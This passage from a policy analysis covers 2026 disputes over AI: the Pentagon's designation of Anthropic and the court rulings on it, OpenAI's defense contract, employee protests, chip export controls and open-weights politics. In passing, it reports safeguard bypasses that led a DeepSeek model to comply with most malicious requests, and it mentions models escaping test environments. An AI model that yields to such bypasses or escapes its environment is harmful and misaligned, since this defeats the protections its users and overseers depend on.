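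Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that this did not describe a company that openly insisted on its contract terms. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

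The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 in a 2–1 decision. That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the department reasonably feared a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

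The different laws explain part of the split, but the judges also read the facts differently. Lin treated Anthropic's limits as words in a contract, while Katsas thought the company could enforce them through training. Both courts noted that the department had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that the dispute was about a contract term, not speech. Lin took it as a sign that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and never really believed it was a saboteur.

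Lin's reading fits the broader measures better. A refused contract term explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, which the contract dispute more plausibly explains.

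Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the ruling, according to the National Law Review article, a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. It is unclear whether a contractor may use Claude in a human resources or accounting system that only indirectly supports its government work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

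Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December, so the second designation still stands.

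The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. According to news reports in Lin's case, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April. But the Defense Department reaffirmed the designation on June 3, Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

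### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the key clauses, which allow a direct comparison.

| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI accepted |
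|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
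| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The clause on weapons is the weakest part of OpenAI's agreement. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it depends on rules that the department partly writes. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules and would keep them in force for its models even if the government later relaxed them. But the published text gives a date only for a 2023 directive, cited for testing autonomous systems. The clause on human control has no date, so the department could argue that it refers to whatever policy is current.

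OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an "edge device", such as a drone's own computer, and it will not install models on such devices. This makes it harder to build a drone that keeps working when an enemy jams its signals, but does less to prevent a weapon that stays connected to a data center, where a model could still pick targets.

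On surveillance, OpenAI ended up much closer to what Anthropic wanted. The first version of its agreement barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing law. It had no specific terms on purchased data, which was Amodei's main example. The Decoder pointed to the loose phrase "all lawful purposes" and described a backlash in which users pushed Claude past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would also need a separate agreement.

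The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new clauses leave room for data on Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else. But if Amodei is right that buying data on Americans is legal, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI that goes beyond the law, just after punishing Anthropic for demanding one. That makes it harder to believe that the department could not accept any such limit on principle, though OpenAI's promise to support "all lawful purposes" may have made this one easier to accept.

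OpenAI said it signed because it believes the US military needs strong AI models as potential adversaries adopt the technology, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the department and the industry. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman also said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, an apparent criticism of Anthropic. Amodei had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

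Google and xAI do not appear to have published their terms in the same detail. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so any new xAI agreement would have had to include it unless the department made an exception. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that Google was close in April to a deal that would allow classified use of its Gemini model without the protections Anthropic had insisted on.

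### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February, some Google and OpenAI employees took Anthropic's side against their own employers' interests and began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the department use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

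The signers thought the department was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). The logic is that of a strike. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor, but if all the companies refuse, the department has no one to turn to. This makes the letter troubling from the Pentagon's point of view, because Anthropic could say that the government was free to buy elsewhere, while the signers hoped to close off that option for the two uses.

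By February 28, 666 current employees had signed the letter, 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Some signed anonymously. OpenAI is far smaller than Google, so its signers were probably a larger share of its staff. The total later approached a thousand (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

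The common front ended that same week, when OpenAI signed its agreement. OpenAI would say that it kept both red lines, and the March 2 changes brought its contract closer to the letter's demands. Staff pressure may have contributed to the changes, but users were also switching to Claude at the time.

Some employees then supported Anthropic in court. Thirty-eight people working on AI filed a brief in the California case, arguing that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI in public. Lin cited the brief as evidence that the punishment chilled speech. OpenAI and Google employees also filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit on March 13 and April 22, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed in a personal capacity, so the briefs do not commit either company.

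The Decoder reports that more than 100 AI employees at Google wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking him to apply Anthropic's two limits to Gemini. In April, more than 560 employees went further and urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. They warned that harmful uses could occur without employees knowing on a classified network, which is cut off from the internet. In May, some staff at Google DeepMind tried to form a union over military contracts. One told Fortune (2026) that they hoped it would help the leadership "grow a spine".

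In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract in response. Current and former employees told Fortune that staff have less leverage now.

### Oversight and command

Anthropic wants Congress to let a federal agency block dangerous models, yet it went to court over the government's demands on its own models. These positions are compatible because the power to forbid something is different from the power to compel it. An aviation regulator can ground an airliner it considers unsafe, but it does not order the manufacturer to remove a safety feature and deliver the plane. Anthropic also wants general rules that Congress writes and courts can review, whereas Hegseth set a three-day deadline for one company in a private meeting.

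But Anthropic's position is less straightforward where no law exists. It asks the state to overrule companies that underestimate a danger, but to defer to a company that sees a danger the law doesn't address. In both cases the more cautious side wins. That rule is defensible for catastrophic risks but harder to defend in a war, where people can also die because a weapon fails to fire. Amodei has since proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would settle the matter more democratically because Congress would decide instead of a supplier.

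OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than the quarrel between their leaders suggests. OpenAI accepted the department's general rule, but it kept "full discretion" over its safety filters and refused to supply models without them. It can therefore still block some lawful military uses through its software, a power Anthropic sought through a contract.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes both approaches risky. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, and motive does not matter, the department could designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk on similar grounds if their relationship deteriorated. The ruling could also conflict with the regulation that Amodei wants. A safety agency might require a developer to train its models to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon could then blacklist the developer for those refusals unless Congress says which of the two prevails.

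## Keeping a lead over China by denying it chips

Anthropic went to court to limit what the US government could demand of it, but it wants the same government to do more to keep advanced chips, chipmaking machines and the outputs of American models away from Chinese developers. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper published on May 14, makes the fullest case for this. It said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that quick action could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

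### The argument, step by step

Amodei believes that AI will soon determine which countries are powerful. In his June essay, he imagined a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, 10 million to intelligence, and so on. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

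In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not prevent conquest by an attacker with powerful AI, because the AI might locate nuclear submarines or hack the satellites that detect missile launches. He admits that this may turn out to be impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says he thinks Anthropic is wrong to expect armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, he points out, and mattered most for communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, China will have time to build a chip industry that American controls cannot reach, and the controls may speed up that work.

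Amodei (2026) wrote in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. This acceleration supports an early date for powerful AI, but it doesn't show that armies can adopt it quickly. Anthropic's timetable is most plausible for hacking, since an intelligence agency could use a new model almost as soon as it had a copy.

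Amodei also fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. A powerful enough system could read a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Citizens without AI of their own could hardly resist. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where on a large scale Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data and monitor communications.

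An American lead would do little to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism inside China, because a surveillance system that runs on two-year-old models might still work very well. Amodei writes that it may even be the default outcome there. The lead would mainly protect people in other countries.

Chinese developers have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, so Anthropic concludes that only a shortage of compute holds them back. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to more efficient algorithms, which is Anthropic's answer to people who think scarcity will make Chinese researchers more inventive. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Only a few companies make these products, so a government can restrict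 them more easily than it can limit another country's talent.

Those companies are in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

China has few chips, yet its models are not as far behind as they should be if chips matter so much. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers smuggle in American chips or rent them abroad, and copy American models through distillation. Without these two shortcuts, the gap in models should grow to reflect the gap in chips. The paper does not show how the figure of 12 to 24 months was reached, and that figure depends on how much of China's progress comes from the shortcuts and how much from its researchers' own skill.

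### The two scenarios

The paper compares a 2028 in which Washington has tightened its policies with one in which it has not.

| | America well ahead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Officials close the gaps in the controls and disrupt distillation | The gaps stay open, or officials loosen the controls |
| Lead of the best American models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
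| World market | Most countries run on American AI | Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to repair their systems and keep Chinese hackers out | The Chinese military gets into more critical infrastructure |
| Who shapes the rules for AI | Democracies | Authoritarian governments |

China's own chip industry is weak in both scenarios, so they differ almost entirely because of American policy. In the second scenario, China serves its home market partly with American chips, which frees its own older chips for export. Selling American chips to Alibaba could therefore help Huawei win customers in a third country.

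This setup leaves out some important possibilities. China might learn to make good chips despite the controls, or because of them. The United States might win a large lead and use it only to go faster. Ding also objects to the idea of two separate national systems, since the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use one of the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic says "race" is a misleading word because there is no finish line, yet it also wants to "lock in" a lead during a short window. Amodei says this is urgent because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the country in front may pull away until nobody can catch it. If he is right, a lead at the critical moment could be close to a final victory.

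### What Anthropic wants Washington to do

Anthropic asks for more money to enforce the ban on smuggling and for an end to Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers. When it published the paper, US law covered the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House had voted 369–22 in January to cover remote access, but the Senate had not acted. The Commerce Department's November 19 rule on remote access has since given Anthropic part of what it asked for.

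The company also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but it can still get some older deep ultraviolet machines and maintenance for them. Cutting these off would limit how many chips China could make itself. Amodei called the MATCH Act, which deals with such machines, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals with chips, "a good first step".

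Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that copying models through large-scale distillation is illegal. It says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It wants American companies to share information about such campaigns with each other and the government, and the government to penalize the companies responsible. Tighter chip controls would also help, because distillation takes compute.

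Such a law would be hard to write because a broad ban on distillation could also restrict American developers. China's Commerce Ministry says many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). ChinAI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Anthropic's loose wording could harm the American AI industry.

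The last request is to export American chips and models to friendly countries before Chinese suppliers become established there. Anthropic supports the Trump administration's program to do this but would not extend it to China. Amodei says that claiming America wins by selling its technology to China is like arming North Korea with nuclear missiles and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

Anthropic has applied a version of this policy to its own sales. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, as Chhabra told the Senate.

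### A coalition of democracies

The United States cannot keep chips from China on its own, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep them from adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other with AI, and coordinate drug approvals and their response to job losses.

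Amodei would draw in other countries by steadily increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit less natural partners that met its standards. For example, a monarchy that wanted a large data center could get the best chips if it accepted the safety rules and gave up AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, he thinks members would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the governments that refused.

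Chips are a better incentive than access to models, because nobody can download a chip. But a country that disliked the terms could still buy Huawei's hardware and run free Chinese models on it. Many governments might settle for a cheaper and slightly worse system, as Anthropic's own second scenario suggests.

The United States, the coalition's leader, would also not yet meet the standards. Members would need the kind of safeguards against repression that Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on government agencies buying personal data for mass analysis. Congress has not passed such a ban.

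The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic. The comparison is fair for supply chains, though Amodei's coalition would in principle be open to any country that changed how it used AI.

### Open weights, and where OpenAI and Google agree

In July 2026, after the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3, some US officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI joined them later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Anthropic did not sign. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of trying to hobble its Chinese competitors.

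In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

He argued that a ban would not address either of his main fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. Such a government might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army, so whether Chinese companies publish their other models makes little difference. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models may make this easier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but a terrorist would not obey a rule written for American businesses.

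Anthropic instead supports tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called these policies narrower than a ban. The tests could still block some open models, because an open model has to be safe even after someone strips out its safeguards. A strict tester might therefore pass the closed version of a model and fail the open one.

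Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while vaccines and other defenses take years to reach everyone.

The two sides agree about distillation. Google and OpenAI signed the letter, which called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it. Anthropic says that both companies have publicly condemned distillation attacks, as has the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Shepard and Eastland report that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in accusing Chinese developers of the practice, and that the US government has agreed to share information to help stop it. China denies the accusations.

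Altman shares Amodei's view of the danger but puts more weight on spreading American AI. He has described the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian governments since at least 2024. He wants to build more data centers and supply allies first, alongside export controls, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Amodei thinks a large lead over China would give American developers time to be careful. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he discussed the danger of the two countries being equally advanced at every stage. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, his solution was to keep a two-year lead through export controls and use part of that time to work on safety.

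Suppose American developers are 18 months ahead and want six extra months to test a model that can design its own successor. If China keeps its pace, the Americans will still be 12 months ahead when they finish. With a four-month lead, the same delay would put them two months behind. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

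This example treats the United States as a single developer, but American companies also race each other. A national lead provides time for safety only if American companies agree to use it that way or a law makes them. Amodei recognizes this in his September plan, which calls for coordination among companies in democratic countries. Some of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

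Anthropic also argues that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. These findings are good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of a model. The American record on that risk is also poor, given the models that escaped their test environments.

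The final claim is that a lead gives Washington leverage. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

### Whether seeking a lead makes the race worse

The best objection to this plan follows from Anthropic's own beliefs. If a country three years behind in AI is as helpless as Amodei says, Chinese leaders who agree with him should see a growing American lead as a threat to their survival. They would have strong reasons to spend more, steal more and take more risks with safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

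Beijing could feel threatened by an accurate reading of Amodei. In his January essay, he wanted democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". After his September essay, the state-run *Global Times* accused him of writing a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering would only disrupt global cooperation on AI, KPBS reports. Chinese officials would probably object to the controls whatever they thought of American intentions, because China wants the chips.

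Hostile language may also reduce public support at home for a deal. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites research suggesting that people become less willing to cooperate with an adversary, even against a shared threat, when they hear that adversary described negatively.

Governments might one day check compliance with an AI agreement using technology built into the chips themselves, which would need China's cooperation. Ding thinks tighter controls would make that cooperation harder to get. He thinks the controls might still be justified, but that Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback. He also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. That result is weak evidence against Anthropic's position because it concerns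 the number of competitors more than the size of the leader's advantage.

Anthropic's main reply is that China was already racing to make its own chips. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the American controls. The controls therefore did not start that effort, but they may still have affected it.

Amodei also doubts that trust would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever secretly continues training while others pause "could inherit the lead". If so, a friendlier American policy by itself would not make a promise to slow down believable.

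Amodei is more hopeful about narrow agreements. He thinks China might cooperate to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, because "even dictatorships" do not want such attacks. In November, he called for wider coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a White House agreement with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can thus still reach some agreements while the controls are in force, but this one does not require either of them to slow AI development.

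In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any slowdown agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of trade restrictions to push Beijing toward a deal that binds both countries. Anthropic favors keeping chip controls in place during the talks, so China would be agreeing to slow down while behind and short of chips. Beijing has more reason to accept that if it fears losing control of AI as much as it fears the United States.

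## Spreading AI widely through open weights and exports

Amodei wants to keep the best chips from China and require tests of powerful models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia worry more about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI while everyone else depends on them. They also think America leads when the rest of the world builds on its technology. So both want strong American open-weight models, and Huang also wants to sell chips to China.

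### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg made his case in a Wall Street Journal op-ed on July 28, 2026, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarizes. On August 10 he published a much longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants to give everyone "personal superintelligence", an AI agent that works around the clock on its user's goals. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power.

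He starts with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often afford better lawyers. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and politics. He argues that people with competing interests check each other, as the branches of a democratic government do, so the safest course is to give all of them the technology.

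For the same reason, he rejects trying to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. People want incompatible things, so one system would have to favor some people over others. Zuckerberg would instead align each agent with its own user, within legal and safety limits. He thinks the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even for responsible reasons. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says centralization worries him more than any specific risk other people discuss.

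He also opposes any policy that delays American releases, "even by a month". He would instead have developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with engineers to help repair critical systems. Officials would get an early warning but no power to stop a release. At Meta, the independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model meets them. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he could replace directors who refused him.

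The thought experiment assumes that people with the same model have roughly equal power. But whoever has more compute can run more copies for longer. Zuckerberg himself argues that police and armies will stay ahead of criminals because they have more compute. A large company would have the same advantage over an ordinary person. After Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states could use open models to entrench themselves.

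A harder problem Zuckerberg raises in the essay is that an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. With 2 percent of the world's compute, it would have about twice the effective compute of everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while reserving most of it for people's own goals. By his own reasoning, however, a competitor that put all its compute into self-improvement would pull ahead. His plan therefore needs a rule that binds every developer, which he does not propose.

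Meta's record on openness is mixed. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025), but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised an open version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also thinks a two-month lead over foreign developers is extremely valuable, yet they can download an open model the day it comes out. He can support open models and still protect that lead only if Meta keeps its best models closed for a while, and he promises to open only "some" of them.

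### Huang's case for selling chips to China

Nvidia mainly supplies frontier developers. It publishes some open models, but it makes most of its money from the processors that other companies use to train and run theirs. Open models create demand for those processors because everyone who runs one needs hardware.

Huang has called the export controls a failure because Nvidia lost much of its Chinese market and the controls encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He argues that selling to China would keep Chinese engineers improving software for American hardware. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, and moving years of work to another company's chips is slow and expensive. In his view, if Alibaba and Moonshot can't buy Nvidia chips, their engineers will write for Huawei's instead, and their open models could help Huawei find customers in other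 countries.

Anthropic expects Nvidia's chip sales in China to leave Huawei with more chips to export. Whether Anthropic or Huang is right depends on whether production or demand limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take no business from it and may free chips for export. If Huawei could make more chips than it can sell, Nvidia's sales would take away customers and programmers who know its system. Either way, Chinese developers would have more compute, so Huang's argument holds only if the benefits of their dependence on American technology outweigh that.

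Huang also objects to rules that put American buyers first. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would have required chipmakers to confirm that they had no pending American orders before filling certain foreign ones. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*, he argued that the act would complicate global supply and weaken American competitiveness. Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

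Zuckerberg disagrees about chips. In his August essay, he says the controls have slowed foreign developers and should continue. Someone can therefore support open models and oppose selling advanced chips to China without contradiction.

### The open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter with 25 signatories. Those listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says Microsoft organized the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. The letter does not mention China, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that it came four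 days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Musk's SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

The signers argue that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices, and that the resulting competition lowers costs and spreads the gains. They also say that customers who run their own copy keep control of their data and do not depend on one supplier. The risk of depending on one supplier had become clearer in June, when Anthropic shut down Fable to comply with the government's order and every customer lost access. A company running a downloaded model could have carried on.

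The letter asks Washington to help startups and researchers get compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It defends distillation as a normal research technique but supports action against unlawful copying. Zuckerberg goes further and wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would help American developers build open models, but Chinese developers could use it to justify distilling American models.

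Openness will help America lead only if people choose American models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days before the letter, and that Huang has called Chinese open models "excellent". Lichtenberg adds that Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of open AI at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, a day after 29 countries agreed to found an AI cooperation organization there. To compete, Zuckerberg wants to improve American open models, partly by loosening limits on training data. He opposes restricting Chinese models because that would leave Americans with worse tools and fewer suppliers.

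### Objections to a standards authority, and Musk's position

Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk helped stop the government-backed version of Hassabis's standards body. Each spoke to Trump separately, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*. They mainly objected that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already the most prominent American developers. The administration then dropped the proposal, but those three companies kept working on a private version.

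They had used the same approach before. In May, Trump postponed his executive order just after calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, TechRound reports. The draft order would have let companies voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release.

The worry about concentration is reasonable, because three companies that pay for a standards body and supply much of its expertise could end up with tests that suit their own products. A public agency with its own budget would reduce this danger, but Huang does not want one either. He said at a conference in September, "We don't need new laws — we don't need new regulations." According to Dataconomy, he has also warned that executives who ask for heavy oversight are probably acting out of self-interest.

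Zuckerberg wrote in August that an industry-wide version of Meta's board review "would be helpful". In September, however, he argued on X that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and said Meta had slowed work on Muse on its own. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that America could lose its lead if it is delayed by one month, because if that is true, developers also have a strong incentive not to wait.

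At a small White House meeting on September 29, Huang challenged Amodei's public statements about what AI can do, and Amodei defended being open about the risks of cyberattacks and job losses, according to Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026).

Musk agrees with parts of both camps. In the past he called for strict AI regulation. In July 2026 he gave the open-weights letter his "full support" on X, according to AskFuzz, and SpaceX later signed it. He had also called Hassabis's plan a good starting point, before lobbying Trump against the kind of body it proposed. NDTV Profit reports that in September he ridiculed a former Anthropic researcher's warnings that AI could destroy humanity, then responded to Amodei's warning with "Dario is right".

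The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that Musk thinks the danger is real but doesn't want his competitors to run the body that deals with it. He signed the White House accord but does not appear to have said which binding rules he would accept.

### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI sells access to its best models and keeps their weights private, yet it signed the letter defending open weights. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which The Next Web says were its first in years. The Next Web describes open weights as the form of AI that reaches allied developers and governments most easily.

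Altman calls his approach "democratic AI". He argues that either the United States and its allies will spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to extend their power. He thinks a technology reflects its makers' values, so selling American AI abroad is a security measure.

OpenAI has sought to spread its AI through agreements with foreign governments. In May 2025 it started OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments versions of ChatGPT suited to their citizens and help with data centers. The program's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and several other companies planned a one-gigawatt data center complex. That July, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government on using AI in public services.

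The UAE is not a democracy, so "democratic" describes the supplier better than the customer. Altman could reply that the Emirates would otherwise buy from China. Amodei would also supply a monarchy, but only on his coalition's conditions. These deals also give a government less independence than open weights would, because OpenAI keeps control of its closed models and the US government can restrict them, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

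Altman and Amodei disagreed over access to AI at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on June 17. Amodei told the leaders that the United States and its democratic allies should set standards together and isolate adversaries such as China, according to TechRound. Altman argued for broad access and warned against concentrating power in too few hands. Five days earlier, the US order against Fable and Mythos had cut off Anthropic's customers in allied countries.

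Their plans overlap more than this suggests. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman's proposed forum was also for democratic countries, and that his colleague Chris Lehane said its standards could help members keep "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Amodei's coalition would be open to newcomers. The main difference is that Amodei starts with what to keep from adversaries and Altman starts with what allies need.

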